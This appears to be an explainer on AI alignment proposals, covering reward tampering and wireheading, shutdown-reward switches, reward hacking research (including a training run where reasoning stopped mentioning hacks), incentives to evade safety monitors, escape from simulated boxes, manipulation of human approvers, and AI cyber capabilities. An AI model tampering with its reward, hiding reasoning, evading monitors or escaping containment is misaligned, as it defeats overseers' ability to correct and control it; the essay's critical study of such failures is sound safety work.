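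One critic replied that interpreting instructions correctly is harder than it sounds. An AI told to "get grandma out of the burning house" might use an ejector seat that kills her, unless it had a detailed model of what the speaker was thinking. This is true, but the objection is weak when the AI is a superintelligence, which would presumably be good at modelling people.

A better reply was that "an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it". In the expected-utility formula, learning more about the world improves an agent's estimates of the probabilities, P, but doesn't change the scores, U.

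Suppose designers give an AI a utility function that counts the dollars in an account. The AI reads their emails and learns that they wanted it to earn the money honestly. Its utility function still counts a stolen dollar the same as an earned one, so knowing which frauds would make them switch it off only makes it better at hiding theft. Comparing the AI to a human subordinate, who asks questions because he wants to please his boss or keep his job, assumes that the AI has a similar motive.

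The reader who proposed a final goal of interpreting instructions was trying to give the AI a motive to care what people meant, and an AI with that goal would care. But this is another goal named in English, and he still has to explain how to instil it. He thought this would be easier than instilling a whole morality, because people can follow social rules they don't personally agree with. His critic thought modelling a speaker's whole state of mind would be harder, and neither had a way to measure the difference.

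The reply about motives fits best when designers write the utility function by hand. Language models now train on huge amounts of human writing, so they learn what words such as "honesty" mean very early in their development. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system could know these concepts without being motivated by them, but argues that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. This is one reason people now dispute whether the old criticism still applies to language models.

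Better tests could settle part of the dispute. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* points out that if you ask a friend to get you coffee, you don't have to explain that you want a drink rather than beans, or that the friend shouldn't steal it. It says that no major benchmark measures how well AI systems fill in such unspoken assumptions, and proposes a metric that would. A good score would be evidence that a system understands requests and usually carries them out as people intend. It would be weaker evidence about the system's motives, because an AI whose only goal was a high score would behave the same way on the test.

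## What goes wrong when a proposal relies on reward?

Some proposals reward the AI for good behaviour instead of stating a goal. Nobody has to define kindness if a person can press a button whenever the AI does something kind. But the person has to press it at the right times, the signal has to reach the AI without interference, and training has to turn the signal into the right motive.

Take an office manager who trains a cleaning robot. Proposals often run together four things that can differ:

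- *What people want* is a clean office.
- *The reward rule* is one point for every kilogram of rubbish in the bin.
- *The reward channel* is the path by which the points reach the robot, here a scale under the bin and a cable to the training software.
- *What the trained robot pursues* might be a clean office, a heavy bin, the points themselves, or something nobody considered, such as moving anything in a black bag.

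A robot that fills the bin with bricks exploits the rule for awarding points. It could also exploit the channel that carries the readings, by sending false ones down the cable. But a robot that throws away someone's gym clothes because they were in a black bag may not be acting to earn points at all.

An entry in *The Friendly AI Game* proposed an oracle whose only desire was to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions. A reader replied that the oracle could alter humans so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible. The entry mistook a rule that counts correct answers for what people want, which is answers to questions they care about.

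People look for the wrong remedy when they confuse a flaw in the reward rule with the AI's control over its reward signal. An AI is "wireheading" when it raises its own reward directly instead of doing what the reward was for. The term comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres through electrodes. *What is wireheading?*, on the EA Forum, recounts that some rats pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst. In the LessWrong thread *Recursion in AI is scary but let's talk solutions*, a critic objected to treating wireheading as a fault in training, like instability or overfitting. If a system's actions let it choose its own reward, the critic wrote, wireheading is "in fact the optimal policy". A more accurate rule won't help, because the system bypasses the rule. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise says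 that a bad rule should be replaced with a better one, but that wireheading calls for a design in which the system can't control its reward signal.

The "Reward Fuse" proposal in *markacochran's Shortform* on LessWrong confuses an AI's reward with its goal. When a tripwire detects that the AI has become dangerous, the reward changes so that shutting down gives the highest reward. markacochran reasoned that an AI would resist a kill switch but pursue maximal reward. This works only if training has produced an AI that pursues reward, and the proposal gives no reason to think it has.

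A critic told the author, markacochran, that nobody could fix the problem from inside the system. An AI that did pursue reward might turn dangerous on purpose to get the reward for shutting down. markacochran responded by adding an absolute prohibition on entering the dangerous state, one the AI would not weigh against any reward. But anyone who could install such a prohibition could forbid the dangerous behaviour directly and wouldn't need the fuse.

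### When tampering pays

Suppose an AI can earn 1 point per step by working honestly. It can also tamper with the reward channel, which earns nothing for 10 steps and then 10 points per step. Over *T* steps, where *T* is at least 10, honest work earns *T* points and tampering earns 10(*T* − 10).

| Steps in the run | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 20 |
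| 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 900 |

A 10-step test shows nothing wrong. An AI that plans for the highest total reward will work honestly throughout, because honesty is the best plan for a run that short, so it isn't hiding anything. The same AI will tamper with the reward channel in a 100-step run. A short test would reveal more if the AI expected a long run and the testers stopped it early, because they would see it receiving no reward while it worked on the channel.

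Designers could try to make the AI short-sighted. Suppose it values a point on the next step at a fraction γ of a point now. Over an unlimited run, honest work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth 10γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). Tampering is worth more only if 10γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.79. An AI with a lower γ won't tamper in this example, however long it runs.

Nick Bostrom suggested a more elaborate version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment* (2025). Bostrom's AI would value secret strings of numbers, called tokens, which people would hand over one at a time and destroy if the AI tried to seize them. The next token would always be worth 99 per cent of all the utility the AI could still gain. If cooperating carries a risk below 1 per cent of losing the next token, its expected value from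 that token alone is more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent of the remaining utility. If rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk, and losing the next token means losing all the later ones too, its expected value is at most 98 per cent.

Bostrom saw that the AI might not trust people to deliver the promised reward. If it thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that they will change their minds or become incapacitated, cooperating is riskier than a rebellion with a 2 per cent chance of failure. Byrnes adds that people now rarely talk about "giving" an AI a utility function, because researchers better understand that training may not produce the motives they intended. He thinks the tokens could be adapted to a trained system but would be only marginally better than a button on a wall.

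### A switch that gives the maximum score

In a 2011 entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, jimrandomh proposed using an AI's drive to maximize its score as a safeguard. The AI would run in a simulated world, and its utility would be a 32-bit integer with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. A switch in the simulation would set the utility to this maximum and then halt the simulation. The designers would leave instructions outside the simulation for finding the switch. If the AI escaped, it would read the instructions, return to the simulation and use the switch, shutting itself down.

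The first reply was that the AI would never do anything useful either, because it would spend all its time looking for the switch. Suppose curing a disease is worth a million points. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the switch has an expected value of about 2.1 million points, so the AI would look for the switch even if it were certain it could find a cure.

A later commenter suggested giving the AI the maximum score for completing the assigned task as well, and making the switch hard to find from inside. This is an improvement, because the AI now prefers whichever route is more likely to succeed. If it has a 60 per cent chance of completing the task and a 1 per cent chance of stumbling on the switch, it will work on the task. But if it also has a 70 per cent chance of breaking out, reading the instructions and returning to the switch, it will break out, so the safeguard has given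 it a reason to escape.

One reader pointed out that the easiest way out of the simulation might involve starting a war or psychologically damaging the AI's creator. Another suggested that an escaped AI could send a subroutine back into the simulation to collect the maximum reward while the AI itself stayed outside, where halting the simulation might not stop it.

People have kept posting versions of this idea. In June 2022, a contributor to LessWrong's *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* proposed "wireheading traps", which are sources of huge utility that an AI can reach only after it passes a certain level of ability. *Wireheading as containment*, a later EA Forum post, cites this thread and a "wireheading bomb" from 2021. Its author concedes that a system receiving a very high reward may defend it aggressively, and asks readers for help with this problem, but the post had received no comments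 by March 2026.

In the tampering example, an AI that has seized its reward channel loses 10 points for every step that people keep it switched off, so it has a motive to stop them. The 2011 proposal handles this better than some later proposals because its switch gives a reward once and then halts the simulation.

Academic researchers have also studied related ideas. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) asks under what conditions it would be a good idea to give an AI the primary goal of being turned off. The 2011 critics found serious faults in one design, but their objections don't rule out every way of making shutdown attractive to an AI.

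### Does a trained system want its reward?

The tampering example describes a planner that values reward, but it doesn't show that rewarding a system produces such a planner. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people were assuming this step. Reward strengthens some of a system's tendencies, but in his view this need not make the system want reward.

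In Turner's example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led to it, such as noticing rubbish and grabbing it. With enough training, the robot makes plans that end with the rubbish put away. Later it becomes clever enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. It foresees that this would make it care more about pressing buttons and less about rubbish. That is a bad result by its present goals, so it leaves the button alone, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug.

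Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin scores the same as one that wants reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make this their main aim.

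Turner's argument still leaves a reason to protect the reward channel. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would strengthen its tendency to press it. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

Turner also makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximiser of reward, which he accepts would kill people and then wirehead forever. He doesn't think any real training method leads to AIXI. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's tendencies to act without having it search for plans in an explicit model of the world.

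Turner gave no count of how many people had made the mistake. He quoted several well-known texts on reinforcement learning (training by reward) that describe the agent's job as maximising reward, and said he had believed this himself while writing his PhD on the subject. Olli Järviniemi, a reviewer on LessWrong, admitted to the same confusion. Turner later described arguing at a workshop with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who had presented trained systems as reward maximisers. One commenter thought the two might have meant different things, since a training process can search for a system that gets the most reward without the system itself searching for reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant the trained system, but the thread contains only Turner's account of the conversation.

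In the most important reply, a commenter argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would get more reward by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task, so training would tend to favour aiming at reward. Suppose a robot has 100 rooms to clean and earns a point for each room where a camera sees a tidy floor. It has time to clean 95 rooms, but in the other five it can only hide the leftover rubbish under a sofa. A robot aiming for clean rooms would earn 95 points, while one aiming for points would also hide the rubbish and earn 100. Turner's claim that both do equally well holds only if the grading is perfect.

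But a robot that wants floors to look tidy would also earn 100 points, without caring about points or thinking about the channel. Designers therefore have good reason to expect imperfect grading to produce the wrong goal, but they can't conclude that this goal will be reward.

Another reply is that the essay doesn't fit language models well. Turner's robot learns about rubbish long before it learns what reward is. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before anyone starts rewarding it, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. Järviniemi temporarily withdrew his favourable review, then restored it with a clarification. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely,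 but that people have to argue for this rather than treat it as true by definition.

Byrnes and Turner expect different outcomes from a reward button because they imagine different setups. In *Reward button alignment*, the designers first let the AI learn a great deal about the world. Then they turn off its competing motives, press the button a few times and let it watch each press on video. The press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward, so the AI comes to want the button pressed. Turner's robot, by contrast, was attending to rubbish when its reward arrived. Someone who proposes a reward button should therefore explain what the AI will notice just before each reward.

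Byrnes calls the reward button a terrible plan, but he thinks people could get useful work from it for a while. In his example, they give the AI an account with $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. They wait a year before pressing the button so that accountants and lawyers can look for fraud. This works only until the AI can manipulate the people or take the button. He considers hiding the button from the AI, but expects this would produce an AI with other reasons to seek power.

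### Two experts' proposal

Experts also confuse a reward rule with what people want. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, wrote a chapter called "Welcome to the Era of Experience" about future AIs that learn mainly from their own experience. They suggest calculating reward from measurements of the world. The reward could depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The system would then use the user's satisfaction to adjust how it chooses and combines these measurements.

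*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) shows how each of these examples could go wrong. An AI could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. User feedback doesn't remove the problem, because an AI that can force someone to exercise can also force them to report being satisfied.

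Silver and Sutton might answer that their plan has two levels. The AI maximises a combination of measurements at the lower level, and the system changes that combination to suit the user at the upper level. Byrnes imagines 100 such measurements, with the user's feedback setting the weight on each. He argues that if every combination gives a powerful AI a reason to do something dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

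He also explains why experts might miss this. Today, when an AI does something unwanted, its programmers turn it off, change the reward and retrain it. This has worked well for game-playing programs, such as one that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It stops working once an AI can foresee its programmers' intervention and plan around it. This method may therefore keep producing better and more profitable systems until shortly before it fails.

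The criticism is strong, but its tone is harsher than the proposal deserves. Silver and Sutton present their scheme as a sketch of one approach, and Silver said in a podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replies that people with their expertise should write out a reward function in enough detail for others to criticize, and he offers to explain how an AI could exploit any function they write down. The challenge is useful, but it doesn't prove that every function would fail. Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists, because human brains also learn from reward and many people are both capable and kind.

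Making the reward short-term would avoid some of the dangers, as it does in the tampering example. An AI trying to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over the world first. But Byrnes points out that such an AI couldn't make good long-term plans, and the ability to do so was one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

### What trained models do

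Experiments with real systems now show the gap between a reward rule and what people want. When a system exploits this gap, researchers usually call it reward hacking. The Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrate the problem with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food and daughter then turned to gold too.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The score rose throughout training, but results on outside tests eventually fell. Habits that the scoring model happened to score highly spread to most answers, and even to the models' written reasoning, which the scoring model didn't evaluate. The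 researchers then had another language model look for bad habits during training and write penalties for them, which allowed training to continue longer and gave better results. This is the repair loop that Byrnes describes, with an AI doing part of the programmers' job, and it helped at this level of ability.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in gridworlds, small games with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without special training for the games, leading models earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the game. Further training by reward didn't correct these failures, as one would expect if the reward doesn't measure safety.

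None of this settles the dispute over whether the models want reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, may value reward, or it may have learned a habit that once earned reward. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes questioned why people were calling it reward hacking when OpenAI's o3 lied to its users. Users see a model after training, when it normally receives no reward, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether lying had earned o3 any reward during training. In the comments on his critique of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes guessed that o3's dishonesty was a minor problem that companies would soon correct, but reward hacking was still a problem in late 2026.

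Penalising misbehaviour depends on catching it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an AI that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor detects it breaking a safety rule. Suppose obeying the rule earns 5 points on average and breaking it earns 10, with a 20-point penalty if the monitor notices. If the monitor catches 20 per cent of violations, breaking the rule earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points, which is more than obeying earns. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 2 points, so obeying becomes better. But if the AI then learns to evade the monitor until it catches only 5 per cent of violations, breaking the rule earns 8 points. More training can therefore make the AI less safe. Baum analyses incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens.

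*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

The model's reasoning mentioned reward hacking less as training went on, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. A person who relied on the reasoning to find hacks would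 have missed these.

This was a small run that wasn't used for any model Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the mentions to disappear in the first run.

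## Which proposals depend on the AI being unable to do something?

Penalties for bad behaviour stop working once an AI learns to evade the monitor. Many other proposals also work only while the AI is unable to do some particular thing, and their authors often don't mention this. Such an unstated premise is an *assumed capability limit*. Similarly, a two-metre wall keeps a zoo animal in only if the animal can't jump that high, so the keepers need to know how high that animal can jump.

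Three entries in *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 thread of proposed goals for an AI, depended on the AI being unable to do something. Readers attacked all three, and two of the proposers tried to save their schemes.

### An AI in a simulated world

cousin_it proposed running an AI inside a simulated universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The AI would believe that no other universe existed. Its goal would be to spell out the answer to a formally stated question at a chosen spot on the grid, where the designers would read it after stopping the simulation. cousin_it was assuming that the AI couldn't discover or affect anything outside the grid.

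One reader replied that the AI might break out without knowing it, by mistaking a fault in the simulation for a strange law of its own physics and exploiting it, much as people exploit quantum mechanics. cousin_it answered that his AI would start out certain of the grid's exact rules and give zero probability to anything strange. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, an idea that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

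Johnicholas then imagined a cosmic ray disturbing the computer, so that the AI saw its universe break one of its rules. The AI could not use Bayes' rule to update on this evidence, because the formula divides by the probability of the evidence, which the AI had set to zero. Johnicholas thought the AI might conclude that its universe was much bigger than it had believed.

As a fix, Alexandros proposed computing every cell at least twice and halting if the results disagreed. This works well against random errors. Suppose a computer gets one cell wrong in every 10¹⁸ calculations and the run needs 10¹⁵ of them. One computer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error during the run. For an error to go undetected, two independent computers would have to get the same cell wrong at the same step, and the chance of that is about 10¹⁵ × (10⁻¹⁸)², or 10⁻²¹. But if the simulation software has a bug, both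 computers will produce the same wrong result and the run won't halt.

Alexandros also suggested placing the simulation inside a second simulated universe, a "moat", and shutting everything down if anything else in the moat changed. This would catch an AI that broke into the moat, but not one that found a flaw in the machine running both universes.

Another objection, from wasistdas, got no reply. It was that the AI might build other AIs to help it, and that these might not share its belief about the universe and could then discover the truth and overthrow it. cousin_it's proposal restricted only the original AI's beliefs.

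### An oracle that only answers questions

One proposal was an oracle AI whose only goal was to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. It would be safe only if it could do nothing except answer and its answers did no harm.

A reader challenged the first assumption by imagining an oracle that had to turn the solar system into computing machinery to answer a hard question. An AI designed to answer correctly has a reason to acquire more computing power, and the entry included nothing to stop it from doing so.

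prase attacked the second assumption. A villain could ask the oracle how to destroy the world. Or the oracle could earn people's trust over years of excellent work, until they asked it how to maximise human utility and followed an answer based on a faulty definition. prase also imagined the oracle giving a philosopher such a persuasive answer about the meaning of life that most people decided life was worthless.

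The philosopher's example breaks the entry's rules, because an AI that can only answer yes or no can't give a persuasive speech. The villain could still get a plan from it, since each answer gives one bit. A plan of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, would take 16,000 questions, and a short computer program could ask them all.

Nobody offered a fix. One reader objected that a faulty definition of utility was a problem for Friendly AI in general rather than a specific way for the oracle to fail. prase replied that he only wanted to show that limiting an AI to communication doesn't make it safe, which his villain had already shown.

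### A designer who must approve every plan

Alexandros's own entry was the rule "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of". The AI would contain an emulation of its designer (a software copy of the designer's mind) and would submit every plan to it. He thought this would also block cheating, because the designer wouldn't approve a plan to deceive or modify the designer. He assumed that the AI couldn't get a bad plan approved.

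Larifari pointed out that an AI following the rule literally would need approval before asking for approval, so it could never act. If the designers allowed exceptions, the AI would use them to modify the emulated designer. Alexandros proposed a single exception that would let the AI ask for approval.

This fixed the logical problem, but cousin_it replied that asking was dangerous because the AI might come across a plan whose wording manipulated the designer into approving almost anything. Alexandros objected that the designer would never have approved a deliberate search for such wording. cousin_it then asked whether the designer would also have to approve each step of the computation that produced the plans. Alexandros wasn't sure that his exception solved this.

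An AI can find manipulative wording without looking for it. Suppose it generates ten million plans, ranks them by how likely the designer is to approve them, and submits the highest-ranked one. If honest plans have at most a 95 per cent chance of approval, and one plan in a million happens to contain manipulative wording that always wins approval, about ten manipulative plans will rank above every honest one. The repair therefore answered Larifari's objection but not cousin_it's.

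A reader whose name is no longer on the site raised the highest-scoring objection to the entry. The AI might plan ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless by itself, that together cause a catastrophe. No human could read the full list of consequences, so the AI would have to pick out the ones that mattered. The reader argued that an AI able to do this wouldn't need oversight. Alexandros admitted that he had no valid response.

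ArisKatsaris offered a partial answer. An AI could report a detail without knowing how much it matters, just as a waitress can mention that the ice cream contains peanuts without knowing whether the customer cares. This helps with a few doubtful details, but the designer still can't read thousands of them. Small risks also accumulate, even when changes don't interact. If each of 10,000 changes has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

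### Strong when useful, weak when dangerous

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has described a mistake that Yudkowsky often finds in alignment plans. Someone proposes a restricted AI but stays vague about what it is for. They answer doubts about its usefulness by imagining a strong AI and doubts about its safety by imagining a weak one, so each answer sounds reasonable but the two describe different AIs.

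The mistake becomes clear when someone names a specific task. In the exchange about the simulated world, Kaj_Sotala suggested several tasks that the AI couldn't do, including translating a book from English into Finnish well enough to satisfy a native speaker.

To translate the book, the AI would need to learn both languages, most likely from a large collection of texts. It would also have to predict how Finnish readers would understand a sentence. It would learn about people, cities and computers from the texts, so it could no longer believe that a grid of cells was all that existed, which was the belief that was supposed to keep it safe. If the designers withheld the texts, the safety argument would hold again, but the AI couldn't translate anything.

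Choosing the translator wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. People use language models to translate every day, so translation doesn't require an AI that could take over the world. The defender would only need a different argument that the translator is safe.

cousin_it didn't make this mistake, because he had limited his AI to formally stated questions. According to Wei Dai, another reader, he wanted to ask for short proofs of theorems and for a fast way to tell whether a logical formula can be true. These tasks require mathematical ability but no knowledge of people, so one AI could be both useful and ignorant of the outside world. Wei Dai asked why anyone would need a simulated universe for this when they could run a theorem prover.

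People disagree about how useful a pure theorem prover would be. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* responds to the claim that one would not help at all. Its author thought only two or three of the listed uses would be practical in the near future, but even those are enough to refute the claim. A critic doubted that people could state some of the problems formally without help from a strongly superhuman AI. If the critic is right, the uses that involve those problems would first require the kind of AI that the restriction was meant to avoid.

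Asking what an AI is for can also be unfair. One reader of Bensinger's account compared the question to demanding that the inventor of a better password system explain what useful things people will do after logging in. A general technique can be valuable before anyone has chosen a use for it. The question is fairer when someone presents a complete plan as both safe and useful.

### Assuming an AI that can do anything

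Critics often made the opposite error by assuming that the AI could do anything. No barrier can hold an AI with unlimited abilities, so this objection applies equally to every barrier and doesn't help anyone choose between them. Suppose a skilled attacker would escape from one simulated world half the time and from a better-built one 5 per cent of the time. A critic who considers only an unlimited attacker would reject both designs and miss the tenfold difference between them.

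Yudkowsky makes a serious argument, however, for imagining that an AI has unlimited power. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would then do something terrible, they have written a program that would hurt them if it had the power. He compares this flaw to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if they expected no such alignment for a century.

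He recommends building the AI so that its safety doesn't rest on guesses about its limits. Programmers might, for example, plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, but that works only if the gains are slow enough for them to react. A better AI would detect the gain itself and pause until somebody approved its new abilities.

This test does distinguish between the three entries, because it examines what the AI would do with power and ignores the barriers around it. cousin_it's AI cares only about one spot on a grid. If it could bring about any outcome directly, it would make the answer appear and have no further use for its power. An oracle that wants to give as many correct answers as possible would remake humanity to ask it easy questions. The test can't yet be applied to Alexandros's entry, because he explained what would stop the AI from acting but not what goal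 it would pursue.

Imagining an AI with unlimited power therefore works well for examining its goal but poorly for comparing barriers. Yudkowsky himself accepts barriers as a second line of defence. For example, he suggests putting the hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to seek outside contact seeks it anyway.

His advice is hard to follow when designers train a system instead of writing its goals by hand, because they may be unable to tell what it would do with unlimited power. They may then have to rely on a capability limit. This isn't an error if they state the limit, keep measuring how close the AI is to it as it becomes more capable, and decide in advance what they will do when it gets closer.

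### If the AI is only somewhat better than people

Suppose the AI is as good as leading specialists in most fields and works much faster, but can't do anything that a large, well-funded organisation couldn't. The table gives a rough judgement of which objections would still apply.

| Proposal | Objection | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | The AI escapes through a software flaw | Probably, if a skilled person could find one |
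| Simulated world | One hardware error reveals the outside world | Probably not |
| Simulated world | AIs that it builds overthrow it | Unclear |
| Oracle | It turns the solar system into a computer | No |
| Oracle | It remakes humanity to ask easy questions | No |
| Oracle | A villain asks it for a destructive plan | Yes |
| Oracle | People learn to trust it and follow a bad answer | Yes |
| Designer's approval | Many small changes add up to a catastrophe | Yes |
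| Designer's approval | A plan's wording manipulates the designer | Perhaps |
| Designer's approval | Nobody has defined what counts as a plan | Yes |

The most spectacular objections disappear. The four marked "yes" require little from the AI and rely instead on human malice, misplaced trust, a reader with too much to read, or a term that the designers never defined. Mass_Driver raised the last of these when he asked how the AI would know what a plan was and when to submit one.

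The thread also contains an objection that would apply to almost any restricted AI, even one that only proved theorems. The AI's results might be so impressive that other people would build their own AIs and leave out the "boring safety crap". This could happen even if the original AI never escaped or behaved badly.

Two of the less certain rows depend on whether an AI can persuade people or break into software. Researchers have since measured both abilities.

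### Can an AI out-argue people?

In 2011, cousin_it cited Yudkowsky's wins in some "AI-box experiments" as evidence that an AI could manipulate its approver. In these games, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, through text alone, to let it out. The games showed that some people give in to a clever human, but nobody could yet run the test with a capable AI.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them.

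The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI also moved opinions 5.9 points further than another 19 persuaders, who were professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

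There is strong evidence against assuming that an AI is harmless because it can only talk. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that the seven models they tested differed clearly. A designer who relies on an AI being unable to do something therefore has to test for that ability in the model actually in use.

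The results also show limits to the AI's persuasiveness. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An oracle trying to reshape human culture would therefore have to keep repeating itself. But the fading doesn't protect someone whose approval the AI needs, because the AI has to persuade them only once.

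The participants were also only discussing policy in a survey, and someone whose job is to refuse dangerous plans might be harder to persuade. But participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt the persuader had lied. This is a problem for any scheme in which a person approves plans based on the AI's own description of them.

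The experiments also suggest that an oracle's designers could limit it by restricting the length and speed of its replies, instead of assuming it is already limited. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had trained for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. Even with this restriction, people would still be talking to the equal of a very good debater.

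### Can an AI break out of its software?

Confining an AI to a simulated world also depends on the AI being unable to exploit the software that runs the simulation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, which proposals often treat as one ability. An AI trying to escape would need both abilities, unless somebody told it about the flaw.

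Claude Mythos Preview is clearly better at cyberattacks than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In three of ten attempts, the model completed the whole attack on a simulated network, which no other model had done. The ability to chain steps matters for containment because a designer who adds a second barrier is counting on the AI failing to get past both.

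The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

People and other AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, many times before the model examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Repeated checking may therefore leave even a strong AI with little to exploit, at least for now.

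This is mildly encouraging for cousin_it's scheme, because a programmer can write the Game of Life in under a hundred lines, which are far easier to check than curl. But the operating system and processor it runs on are much larger, and a flaw in either could let the AI escape. A scheme that lets the AI browse the web or send email has even more software to check and also gives the AI people to talk to.

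## Is using one AI to align another a mistake?

Designers who aren't sure of an AI's limits might use a second AI to watch it. The second AI could also examine the first one's internal workings, look for problems in its plans, or help design a safer successor. In September 2022, Wentworth guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers to alignment from machine learning start with a scheme of this kind. He counted it among a few bad ideas that most newcomers share.

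Wentworth used the figure in an argument about whether to fund almost everyone who wanted to try alignment research. Some people favored this approach, much as venture capitalists back many start-ups and hope that a few succeed. It works best when the projects differ. If 75 of 100 funded newcomers start from the same idea and that idea can't work, all 75 grants fail.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he didn't think these were bad ideas. He considered them reasonable directions, though nobody knew how to make them work yet. He objected that they are "entire research topics unto themselves" and not solutions. A newcomer who suggests training an AI to criticise another AI's plans has picked a research topic but still has to propose a way to do it.

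Another commenter asked Wentworth why he considered the ideas bad. He gives his reasons across a sequence of posts called "Why Not Just...", arguing against a slightly different scheme in each.

### Mistakes that people can't see

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from a bigger monster. People need an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so they can't correct any that the overseer misses.

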